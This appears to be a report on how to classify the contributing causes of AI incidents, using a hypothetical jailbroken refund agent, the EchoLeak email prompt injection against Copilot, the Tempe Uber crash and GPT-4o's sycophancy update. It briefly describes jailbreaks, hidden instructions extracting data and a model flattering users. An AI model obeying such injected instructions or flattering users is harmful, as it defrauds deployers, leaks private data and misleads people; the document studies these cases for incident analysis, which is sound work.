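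CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, focused its taxonomy on the harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the taxonomy requires an entity that experienced a harm and a direct link between that harm and the AI system. This helps keep the refund agent's two harms separate. CSET's later paper, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, also covers causes. It draws six mechanisms from more than 200 cases and divides them into intentional and unintentional harm. The refund agent case belongs in both groups, because the customer intended the fraud and the retailer did not.

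The largest of these datasets allows several labels for the subject of an incident but only one for its cause. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Each incident gets one or more labels from a list of risk domains based on MIT's, so the refund agent incident could appear under fraud, privacy and security weaknesses. But each incident gets only one causal tag, with one value each for entity, intent and timing, as in MIT's causal taxonomy. For the refund agent, the coder would have to choose among the customer (human, intentional, after), the model (AI, unintentional, after) and the retailer's staff (human, unintentional, before).

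The AI Incident Database holds several taxonomies, partly because reasonable people can classify the same incident differently, as McGregor (2021) explains in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. An incident can therefore have a human cause in one taxonomy, a technical failure in another and a financial harm in a third. Together, these labels describe more of the refund agent case than any one taxonomy does, but the reader still has to guess how they connect.

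### What ticking every box loses

An advantage of RiskNet's single tag is that its three values all describe the same cause. The tag would lose this advantage if coders could tick both values in each field, which is an obvious way to try to improve it.

For the refund agent, a coder would tick human and AI, intentional and unintentional, and before and after deployment. All six ticks are correct, but they allow eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). Only three of these occurred, and the record doesn't show which. Someone searching the database for AI systems that intentionally caused harm would find the refund agent, because "AI" and "intentional" are both ticked, although it was the customer who intended the harm.

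Eight causal types can form 255 sets (2⁸ − 1), and 193 of them would produce the same six ticks in the record. Those 193 sets range from two causes to all eight.

A free-form list of causes has a similar problem. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found no field for causes among the basic fields of two major databases. It proposed one called "Incident cause(s)", which would hold both root causes and contributing factors. This is better than having no field, but an entry such as "jailbreak, approval off, early launch" doesn't record who did each thing or what it led to.

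Cybersecurity analysts addressed this problem years ago with VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. The telecoms company Verizon uses it for research on data breaches, and the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) describes how that government built parts of it into its own reporting standard. A VERIS record covers who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and what happened to those assets, such as a loss of confidentiality. The record can list several values for each of these.

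In *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us*, Spitler (2017) gives an example in which malware at a dental office captures the password for the office's bank account, and a thief uses it to send $51,201 to Romania. If one record lists both the dental office and the bank as victims, nobody can tell from it which one had the malware and which one ran the banking application. An analyst might then recommend two-factor authentication to dentists, although the bank runs the application, or malware protection to the bank, which had no infection. Researchers using VERIS therefore split such a case into two linked records, each with one main victim.

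Splitting works less well for the refund agent. The retailer and the customers whose addresses leaked suffered different harms, but both came from one conversation with the model. Two records would repeat most of the causes, and anyone counting incidents would have to remember to count them as one.

A list of labels also loses the order of events. VERIS's guide for beginners includes an espionage case in which an employee opens an attachment, malware records a password, and the attacker uses the password to log into a server and steal documents. The finished record marks hacking, malware and social engineering as "True", and only its one-line summary gives some indication of which led to which.

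### One row for each factor

Verizon's *Unbroken chains* (2019) describes a change to VERIS that allows a separate record of each step in an attack, with an actor, action, asset and attribute, any of which can be unknown or left out. The new data showed patterns that a list of "True" values could not. Malware was common in the middle of attacks but rarely the first step, because attackers mostly delivered it by hacking or by deceiving someone. Deception often started an attack and seldom ended one. This affects which defences make sense, since malware that arrives by email and malware that an employee brings in on a USB stick call for different protection.

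The same design works for AI incidents, with one row for each contributing factor instead of each step of an attack. The table below also reflects interviews that the retailer's investigators held with staff. The investigators found no sign that anyone wanted the fraud, but could not establish whether the approval step was switched off because of the hurry.

| No. | Factor | Actor | Deliberate act? | Harm intended? | When | Contributed to | Evidence | Confidence |
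|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jailbreak | Customer | Yes | Yes | 24 March, after launch | Row 2 | Chat log | High |
| 2 | Model complies | AI system | Unknown | Unknown | 24–25 March, after launch | False refunds, revealed addresses | Chat log, payment records | High |
| 3 | Approval step off | Retailer's staff | Yes | No | 12 March, before launch | Large false refunds | Configuration log, interviews | Medium |
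| 4 | Alerts sent to unread mailbox | Retailer's staff | Unknown | No | About 10–16 March, before launch | Later false refunds | Alert settings, mail server log, interviews | Medium |
| 5 | Launch moved forward because of rival | Retailer's managers | Yes | No | 4 March, before launch | Rows 3 and 4 | Minutes; effect inferred | Low |

A search of this table for an AI system that intended harm would find none, because only the customer's row has a "Yes" for intended harm. The "Contributed to" column also preserves the connections in the causal graph, so each harm stays linked to its own causes.

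"Confidence" here means confidence that the factor contributed, not just that it happened. The approval step was certainly off, but its rating is only medium because a person approving the refunds might still have missed the fraud. The managers' decision is just as certain, but its effect on the other rows is a guess. The VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents, also has a confidence field, with the values "High", "Medium", "Low" and "None". In its schema, *vcdb-merged.json*, that field applies to the whole record, so a single value would have to cover both the evidence from the chat log and the guess about the managers' decision.

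The coder entered "Unknown" twice for the model because it is unclear whether the model mistook the fraud for a legitimate request or recognised it and paid anyway. The supplier's reasoning traces might help to settle this, and the coder can update the row if they do.

The hardest row is the third. The staff switched off the approval step on purpose but did not want anyone to commit fraud. With a single field for intent, "intentional" would put them in the same group as the customer, while "unintentional" would suggest that somebody had clicked the wrong button. Existing schemes have trouble with this kind of decision:

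- The OECD's category of operator error includes "incorrect system configuration", which makes a decision look like a slip.
- MIT's causal taxonomy considers whether the outcome was expected, so the decision would probably count as unintentional, along with any real slip.
- VERIS's *Threat Actions* excludes from "error" anything done "intentionally or by default that later proves to be unwise or inadequate". The decision could be "misuse" if it broke the retailer's own rules. If a manager had approved it, neither category would fit.

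Recording the act and the harm in separate columns solves the problem and also helps the retailer choose the right repair. If the act was a slip, the retailer needs safer default settings or a second check. If it was deliberate, the retailer should find out why the decision seemed acceptable and who has the authority to switch off a safeguard.

In VERIS, "misuse" covers only insiders and business partners who abuse access they already have, so the customer's jailbreak would be "hacking". A search for "misuse" in a dataset that combines VERIS and AI incident data could therefore return abuse by the retailer's staff but miss the customer's jailbreak.

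### Separating "unknown", "none" and "several"

Each factor has its own row in this table, so "Several" should never be a value. This avoids the problem with "Other" in the MIT repository, which combines mixed cases with unclear ones.

It is harder to interpret a missing row. If a record has no row for competitive pressure, either the coder looked for it and found none, or nobody looked. The record therefore needs a short checklist of the kinds of cause it covers, with one of these entries for each:

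- **Present:** at least one row describes such a factor.
- **None found:** someone checked a source that would probably have shown it.
- **Unknown:** someone looked, but the evidence does not settle the question.
- **Not examined:** nobody has looked yet.

Suppose a coder has only a newspaper story about the fraud, with no mention of safeguards. The coder should enter "unknown" for deployment context, because a journalist would not normally see the configuration log. If the coder had the minutes, and they showed that managers moved the launch to catch a holiday sale but contained no mention of rivals, "none found" would be reasonable for competitive pressure.

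Some schemes separate these meanings better than others. The Queensland Government uses "Other" for an asset that doesn't clearly fit the named types and "Unknown" for one that is unclear or not yet known. The VERIS Community Database also has "NA" in many fields, for questions that don't apply. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", but "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that kind. If no journalist asked the customers how they felt about their leaked addresses, the rating for psychological harm would be the same as if investigators had interviewed all of them and found nobody upset.

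Software can blur the difference between "not examined" and "unknown", so it is useful to have a separate label for each. Verizon's tools for VERIS include a script that adds "unknown" where a record would otherwise be invalid. A record with a date, an identifier and "Unknown" for the actor, action, asset and attribute is valid. Someone reading it later can't tell whether an investigator failed to identify the attacker or a program filled in the blank.

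### Naming a main factor without deleting the rest

Many database users will still want one main cause for each incident. The coder can add a field that gives the row number of that cause, such as "Main factor: 1". The other rows stay in the record, so anyone who disagrees can choose a different one.

The field also needs to name the rule behind the choice, because sensible rules give different answers for the refund agent:

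| Rule for choosing the main factor | Result |
|---|---|
| The only actor who intended the harm | Row 1, the jailbreak |
| The failure closest to the harm | Row 2, the model's compliance |
| The safeguard that the retailer could restore fastest | Row 3, the approval step |
| The earliest decision by the retailer | Row 5, the launch date |

Coders should also be able to enter "no main factor". The OECD's form has no separate field for this because the ranking is built into its labels "direct cause" and "contributing factor". A reporter who thinks the customer and the model mattered equally can tick both "direct cause" and "intentional misuse", but ticking "direct cause" ranks the model first.

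### Keeping coders from ticking everything

If coders tick every label that might conceivably apply, most incidents will end up with most labels, and the labels will no longer distinguish one incident from another. The OECD table above shows how easily this can happen. A row takes more work to fill in than a box takes to tick, which helps, but coders also need some rules:

1. Attach a passage, log entry or document to every row.
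2. Name the harm or the row that the factor contributed to, and note the result of the but-for test.
3. Use one row for facts with the same actor, intent, timing and remedy. Twelve jailbreak messages from one customer are one factor.
4. Do not list harms as factors. The revealed addresses belong in the "Contributed to" column.

The retailer's staff were responsible for both the approval step and the mailbox, but the third rule keeps the two separate because fixing one would not fix the other.

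VERIS has a stricter rule, which would exclude too much here. Its *Threat Actors* (2014) does not count an employee as an actor in a breach if they accidentally misconfigured an application and left it open to attack. That makes sense for statistics about attackers, but in the refund agent case it could exclude whoever chose the mailbox, and the retailer would have one less reason to fix the mailbox.

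Capping the number of rows would also be a mistake. Pittaras and McGregor's first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 technical failure causes each, not counting human or organisational causes. With a limit of three, coders would probably keep the most dramatic causes and drop the background conditions, which single-category coding already tends to miss.

### What the extra detail costs

The main argument against recording labels this way is that it takes time. Pittaras and McGregor needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident while they were still inventing labels, and about three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed. At the faster rate, assigning only technical labels to RiskNet's 54,386 incidents would take roughly 2,700 to 4,500 hours. Rows for people and decisions would add to that time.

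CSET's experience also suggests that detailed coding is hard to sustain. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in CSET's taxonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, two people classify every incident independently before a peer review. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, about 12 a month, and has since stopped.

Language models can do the work much faster, but the results still need checking. The model that Zhang and colleagues used for all their incidents chose the right entity in 80 per cent of test cases, intent in 78 per cent and timing in 94 per cent. All three were therefore right in somewhere between 52 and 78 per cent of cases, depending on how much the errors overlapped. That was for one causal tag per incident, whereas the refund agent has five rows. They used a fairly small open model, and a leading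 model would probably do better.

The evidence is also often uncertain. In Pittaras and McGregor's 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were only "potential". Verizon warns that many security records lack the detail needed to follow an attacker's path. The AI Incident Database records public allegations without checking every factual claim, so the evidence column should also show who made each claim. Readers need to know if the only source for the jailbreak is the retailer's press statement, because the retailer has an interest in blaming the customer.

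A coder with only that press statement could fill in the first two rows and perhaps the fifth. The missing rows would make the incident look simpler than it was, and a thoroughly investigated fraud would seem to have more causes than one nobody looked into. The checklist reduces this problem by showing what remains unknown, but can't eliminate it.

Simple lists of labels are still useful, despite the criticism above. VERIS's guide for beginners says that organisations can stop after answering yes-or-no questions about actors, actions and assets, and will "probably have better analytics than most organizations". An organisation can use those answers to count the incidents that involved a jailbreak, but not to find out how often a jailbreak succeeded because someone had switched off a safeguard.

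The guide's advice to add detail in stages also suits AI incidents. Coders can complete the checklist for every incident, because it takes a minute or two per incident and can be done from a news story. They can then write rows for incidents that caused serious harm or have good evidence, such as an official investigation or the company's own logs. If an incident has both a checklist and rows, the checklist would have to be filled in from the rows to keep the two consistent.

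## Classifying contributing factors, from the model to the market

The refund agent's five rows describe each factor in words that fit only that case. Counting how often companies switch off a safeguard before launch requires categories that apply to every incident. Safety researchers usually sort factors by *level*. They start with whoever or whatever acted last and move outwards to the working conditions, the supervisors, the organisation and its regulators.

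### Reason's layers of defence

In James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*, several barriers stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and these weaknesses open and close at random. Harm follows when the holes in all the slices line up. The retailer had three barriers against large false refunds: the AI model's rules, the approval step and the alerts.

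According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the metaphor draws attention to the system rather than the individual, and to randomness rather than deliberate action. Looking at the whole system is useful for AI incidents, but treating failures as random can mislead. The customer deliberately searched for a hole, and the hurried launch may have opened two others at once.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that the assumptions of an accident model shape the results of an analysis. The domino model, from the 1930s, describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. Four of them mainly concern the person who made the mistake, so an analyst who uses this model will mostly find mistakes.

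### HFACS and AcciMap

In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) wrote that human error had played a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. Most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error, which made it hard to work out what to change. Their system, HFACS, turns Reason's layers into four levels with fixed categories.

| HFACS level | What it covers | Refund agent |
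|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by whoever does the task | The model complies |
| Preconditions | That worker's surroundings, equipment and condition | The refund tool pays large sums without approval |
| Supervision | Poor oversight, badly planned work, problems left uncorrected | Staff switch off approval; nobody reads the alerts |
| Organisational influences | Resources, climate and processes | Managers bring the launch forward |

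The table puts the agent in the pilot's role, as the worker. The customer doesn't clearly fit, because HFACS classifies the failings of people doing a job, not attacks on them. The rival doesn't fit either, because the original HFACS has no level above the organisation.

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, argues that fixed categories make it easier to find patterns across many accidents and should make coding more reliable. But the categories can restrict analysts to certain types of failure, and each industry needs its own set.

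AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, extends further up, with six levels running from equipment and surroundings through staff, managers and the company to regulators and government. Later researchers added national and international bodies. The analyst lists everyone who shares responsibility for safety, identifies what each of them did or failed to do, and links these actions and failures with arrows. AcciMap has no fixed categories, so it suits any industry, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement, and findings from many maps are hard to combine.

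Rasmussen also thought that organisations drift from safe to unsafe practice over time, under economic and other pressures. This idea is the closest either scheme comes to covering competitive pressure. However, Stanton and colleagues found that AcciMap covers Rasmussen's six other principles of accident causation but not this one, because a single map cannot show change. A dated timeline can show some of this change.

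### Three groups of causes for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts this way of thinking to AI agents. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups.

*System factors* stay the same from one use of the agent to the next, so they can cause a whole class of incidents. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the *scaffolding* (the code that passes inputs to the model and acts on its outputs). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

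*Contextual factors* depend on the particular use. They concern the task, the tools or the information available. A customer-support agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests keeps it from looking up a customer's past orders.

*Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled its task, and the term does not imply a human-like mind. The paper divides them into observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and illustrates them with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

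- **Observation:** it overlooks code that already does part of the job.
- **Understanding:** it does not realise that subscriptions need repeat billing.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists.
- **Action:** it leaves out the handling of errors.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the other two groups, so they are a poor choice when an incident gets only one label. Many agent incidents will end in a cognitive error, just as most car crashes end with something a driver did, and counting these errors would help little in deciding what to repair.

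The paper's main worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data through Microsoft's Copilot. The system factor is that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from going to an outsider. The contextual factor is that an attacker had placed a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error was one of understanding if Copilot did not recognise the instructions as malicious, and one of decision-making if it did. The public documents do not settle which occurred.

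Sorting causes this way helps identify several repairs. For a similar attack through a web page, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests both filtering inputs better and blocking the agent from sites known to contain malicious text. But the scheme handles misuse poorly. It classifies both an attacker's email and an out-of-date web page as problems with "information", a label that doesn't show whether anyone intended harm. A coder still needs separate columns for the actor and the intention.

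### Factors that fit two groups

Some factors belong in more than one group. An agent's reward function, which scores the agent's behaviour during training, is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of a task, which is part of the context. The paper advises analysts to use the group that best helps them find a remedy, or to use both. If the reward function is wrong, developers could redesign it or communicate the task's goals more clearly.

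This works well within one investigation but less well for statistics. A developer's coder will tend to look for remedies in the system and a deployer's coder in the context, so they could put the same factor in different groups. It is safer to record both labels on one row and count rows, not labels.

### Adding the organisation

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions HFACS and its organisational influences in the introduction, but its own list of factors has no entry for managers, staffing, deadlines or rivals. Only the first two facts of the refund-agent case fit that list comfortably, and classifying the other three requires adding an organisational level.

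| Level | Refund agent | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive error | The model complies (fact 2) | The model's supplier |
| System | Whatever in the training or instructions let the jailbreak work; unknown | The supplier, or the retailer if its instructions were at fault |
| Context | The jailbreak (fact 1); a refund tool that needs no approval | The retailer, by restricting the tool |
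| Organisation | Approval switched off (fact 3); launch brought forward (fact 4); alerts unread (fact 5) | The retailer's staff and managers |

The missing approval step appears twice because it is both a tool setting and a staff decision. Switching approval back on would fix the setting. To prevent a similar decision, the retailer would also have to change who may switch off a safeguard before a launch. In the record, the step should stay on one row with two labels.

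Fact 4 includes the managers' decision, inside the retailer, and the rival's launch, outside it. The row records the decision, because a rival cannot move another company's launch date. The same row lists competitive pressure as the reason for the decision.

### The Tempe crash, level by level

A pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a good test of these schemes because the NTSB had access to the vehicle's data, the company's records and its staff. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of Uber's modified Volvos was on the second loop of a regular test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle, was crossing the road away from any crosswalk as the car approached at 45 mph.

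During the last 5.6 seconds, Uber's software tracked her but kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

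The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

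The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. When police repeated the scene at night, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

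One contributing factor at Uber was too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The company already had evidence of this problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it checked videos from inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the videos of the operator in the crash.

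In September and October 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easier, and the smaller crews let Uber run more test cars. The NTSB found that the cut placed more demands on the remaining operator and removed a safety backup.

| Level | What the NTSB found | What Uber changed or the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|---|
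| Operator | Watched a phone | Uber began monitoring operators' attention in real time |
| Software | Did not expect jaywalking; delayed braking | Uber changed both |
| Safeguards on the car | Volvo's emergency braking was off | Uber left it on |
| Supervision | One operator per car; videos seldom checked | Uber restored the second operator |
| Organisation | No safety division or formal safety plan | Uber should finish setting up a safety management system |
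| State government | No safety review before testing | Arizona should require applications and have experts assess them |
| Federal government | Companies' safety self-assessments were voluntary | NHTSA should make them mandatory and evaluate them |

A fix at any one of several levels could have saved the woman's life. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

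The repair of Volvo's braking is also evidence about Uber's motives. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had solved a real technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command took priority. The NTSB did not explain in its findings why Uber had not done this earlier, and competitive pressure is only one possible reason.

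The probable cause is at the lowest level of the table, although the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, considered the higher levels more fundamental. He called the actions of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", meaning Uber's safety culture (Transport Topics, 2019). Someone who coded only the probable cause would record a distracted driver and omit the safety culture.

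### Eight methods on the same crash

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods to find one that a future British road-accident investigation body could use. Their AcciMap had 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels, up to the lack of international standards for testing automated cars. It led to 21 possible recommendations. Their HFACS analysis listed 12 failures, none of them at a level above Uber. The fault tree covered the immediate causes and used only AND gates, because it described a crash that had happened.

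Only AcciMap and Leveson's CAST covered every level from equipment to government. Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which also did best on their practical criteria, such as ease of use and training time. They based those practical ratings on their own experience, but favouritism is unlikely because Stanton helped invent one of the methods they didn't recommend. A bigger weakness is that most of the methods had little or no published evidence that different analysts would reach the same result.

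The comparison also came out before the full NTSB report and relied partly on news articles. Stanton and colleagues described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but NTSB investigators found that the streetlights lit the woman's path well enough for the operator to see her. Stanton and colleagues also wrote that Uber's engineers had switched off Volvo's braking because false alarms could make the ride erratic, while the NTSB gave the radar conflict as the reason. A method that covers more levels finds more causes, but it also gives analysts more chances to make factual errors.

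The best compromise for an incident database is probably AcciMap's levels, with a short list of categories at each level. Researchers have built such lists for crashes involving heavy goods vehicles, and Stanton and colleagues recommend adapting them for cars.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

Factors at the same level can also combine. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

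The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

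Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal supplies 70 per cent of the total reward, that sycophancy appears when its share falls below 50 per cent, and that each of three changes reduces the share by 8 percentage points. Any one change leaves 62 per cent and any two leave 54, so the model passes every test until all three are made together, which leaves 46. Removing any one of them would have prevented the problem, so each is a but-for cause.

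If each change took away 12 points instead, one alone would leave 58 per cent, which is still safe, but any two would leave 46. With all three in place, removing just one would only bring the figure back up to 46, so the but-for test would not identify any of them as a cause. An investigator would have to test the changes in groups. OpenAI has not published figures that would show which of these cases is closer to what happened.

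The organisation also contributed, because OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

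*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses the update as an example of a system factor. The training changes fit that label, but the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers belong at the organisational level. It is also unclear whether the case was an incident under the OECD's definition. OpenAI described mental health risks and a risk of emotional over-reliance, but not harm to any particular user, so its account alone supports only the label "hazard".

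### Evidence for competitive pressure

Almost every AI company has rivals, so the existence of competition is not evidence that it contributed to a particular incident. A coder needs evidence about a decision, and three kinds are especially useful:

- **Dated decisions.** A launch date that moved two days after a rival's announcement suggests a link, but the timing could be a coincidence.
- **Shortened tests or reduced staffing.** A comparison with the original plan can show that the organisation accepted more risk, but not why.
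- **Internal messages, minutes or interviews.** These can supply the reason, especially if someone wrote it down before the harm occurred and had no need to defend the decision.

Even when the reason for a decision is clear, a separate test is needed to show whether the decision affected the harm. The table applies these questions to the three cases.

| Question | Refund agent | Tempe crash | Sycophancy update |
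|---|---|---|---|
| Did a decision weaken a safeguard or cut the time for safety work? | Yes, managers moved the launch on 4 March | Yes, Uber removed the second operator in autumn 2017 | OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts but reported no shortened tests |
| Does evidence name rivals or the market as the reason? | Yes, the minutes | No, Uber said that it wanted to run more test cars | No |
| Did the decision contribute to the harm? | Possibly, through the approval step and mailbox | Probably, by adding to the operator's tasks and removing a backup | The launch exposed users to the behaviour |
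| Entry for competitive pressure | Present, low confidence | Unknown | Unknown |

Uber may have wanted more test cars because it was racing other companies. Stanton and colleagues mention considerable competition to put the first fully autonomous car on the road, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe engineers who worried about comparisons with competitors. But a company with no rivals might also want to finish testing sooner. The NTSB's findings don't connect the staffing change to a competitor, so "unknown" is the fairest entry.

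OpenAI's explanation does not mention rivals, but companies seldom discuss them when they explain a mistake in public, so coding competition as "none found" would be too strong. A coder would need to see the company's internal discussion from before the launch to judge whether competition contributed.

### Where to stop

Without a stopping rule, an analyst can trace almost any incident back to the market. The retailer hurried because of its rival, the rival hurried because of its investors, and the investors wanted higher returns. Each explanation may be true, but it is less useful than the one before it.

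A coder should therefore add a factor from the next level up only if it meets three conditions:

1. Evidence connects a specific decision or omission at that level to a factor already in the record.
2. An identifiable person or body could reasonably have acted differently.
3. Acting differently would probably have prevented the harm or made it milder.

"The market" fails the second condition because it is not a person or body that makes decisions. Competitive pressure can still appear as the reason for a company's decision. If a regulator could have limited that pressure, for example by requiring approval before companies test on public roads, the regulator's failure to do so can have its own row.

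The NTSB addressed each of its recommendations to a named recipient: Uber, Arizona, NHTSA or the association of state motor-vehicle authorities. Coders can use this as a quick check on when to stop adding factors. If they cannot name anyone who should receive a recommendation about the next factor, the list is probably long enough. For Tempe, the list ends with the state and federal governments. For the refund agent, it ends with the managers who moved the launch, because the rival had no reason to delay its own product. The timeline can still include the rival's launch as background.

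Some pressures affect a whole industry, and no single body can remove them. Under this rule, such a pressure will never get its own row, even though it is the kind of structural cause that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to notice. Coders can still search the recorded reasons. If 30 of 100 incidents involved a launch that managers had rushed because of a rival, that would be a better argument for an industry-wide rule than 100 records that all end with "competition".

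### Do long lists dilute responsibility?

Listing 39 decisions, actions and events that led to the woman's death in Tempe can seem to excuse everyone involved, because each looks like a small part of the cause. Uber could then blame Arizona, the operator and the pedestrian.

In this case, though, the short answer may have done more to protect Uber. Visual Expert, a commentator's website, criticised the NTSB for naming the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors. It called this "highly surprising" because the agency had accepted evidence that people quickly become less alert when they monitor highly automated cars. A longer list that didn't rank the causes would have avoided this criticism.

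One party's failure also does not make another party less responsible. Arizona's failure to review Uber's tests did not make Uber's decision to remove the second operator more acceptable. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg criticised the operator, the pedestrian, Uber and NHTSA in a single statement in the NTSB report, and still called the crash predictable and avoidable.

Investigators can also leave blame to others. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars parties from using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Courts must use other evidence to decide who should pay, however many factors the agency lists.

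The objection is stronger when it concerns wording. "Inadequate safety culture" and "overtasking of driver" describe real problems without identifying anyone who made a decision, whereas "Uber cut the crew from two to one in autumn 2017" identifies Uber as the decision-maker. Similarly, "weak launch governance" would spread responsibility across the whole retailer, while "staff switched off the approval step on 12 March" identifies a decision, a date and a team that can explain it.

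## Checking whether coders agree

A label is only useful in a count if another coder would have chosen it too. To test this, at least two coders need to label the same incidents independently under the same written rules. In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, the communication scholar Krippendorff explains that such tests usually measure whether someone else can replicate the coding rather than whether it is accurate, because there is seldom a correct answer to compare it with.

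Suppose coder A records misuse, malfunction and deployment context for the refund agent, while coder B records only misuse and deployment context. Neither records competitive pressure, which has the weakest evidence.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

Agreement between A and B is either 0 or 75 per cent, depending on how it is calculated. If only identical sets of labels count as agreement, it is 0, although the coders agree on most of what happened. If each of the four labels counts separately, they agree on three, because both recorded misuse and deployment context and both left out competitive pressure. But this second figure rises as unused labels are added to the scheme. If the scheme had 25 labels and neither coder used the extra 21, they would agree on 24 of 25, or 96 per cent, without agreeing on anything more about the fraud.

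The same thing happens with real data. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 300 incident records, choosing up to five of 32 possible responses to each incident, such as a lawsuit or an internal investigation. They chose identical sets for only 27 per cent of the records. But they agreed on about 95 per cent of the 9,600 individual decisions about whether to apply a label (300 × 32), mostly because both left most labels out.

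Zhang and colleagues reported an even more extreme case with RiskNet, their dataset of news reports. Language models given instructions but no special training were right on 83 to 86 per cent of individual decisions about risk subdomains. Their F1 score, which ignores labels that both the model and the experts left out, was only 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 25 subdomains and one correct label, a program that assigned no labels would be right on 96 per cent of decisions.

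Coders can also agree by habit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies only 2 per cent of the incidents in its tracker as pre-deployment. Someone who wrote "after deployment" every time, without reading anything, would match a perfect coder on 98 per cent of them. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

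Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 98 per cent, so kappa is 0.

Kappa can also understate agreement. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators judged nearly every sampled item correct. They mostly agreed, but kappa fell towards zero because their judgments varied so little. The study therefore also reported the raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, a measure less distorted by such lopsided data. For a rare label such as competitive pressure, it is worth publishing how many incidents got the label from both coders, from only one, and from neither.

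### Jaccard similarity and MASI

*Jaccard similarity* is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that at least one of them used. A and B share two of the three labels they used between them, so their similarity is 2/3. Adding 21 labels that neither coder uses to the list does not change it.

Passonneau (2006) proposed a stricter measure, MASI, in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. MASI multiplies the Jaccard similarity by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label that the other lacks. If the sets share no labels, MASI is 0. B's set is contained in A's, so their MASI is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

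The table compares A's three labels with four possible answers from a second coder.

| Second coder's labels | Identical? | Label by label | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, malfunction, deployment context | Yes | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Misuse, deployment context | No | 75% | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Misuse, deployment context, competitive pressure | No | 50% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Competitive pressure | No | 0% | 0 | 0 |

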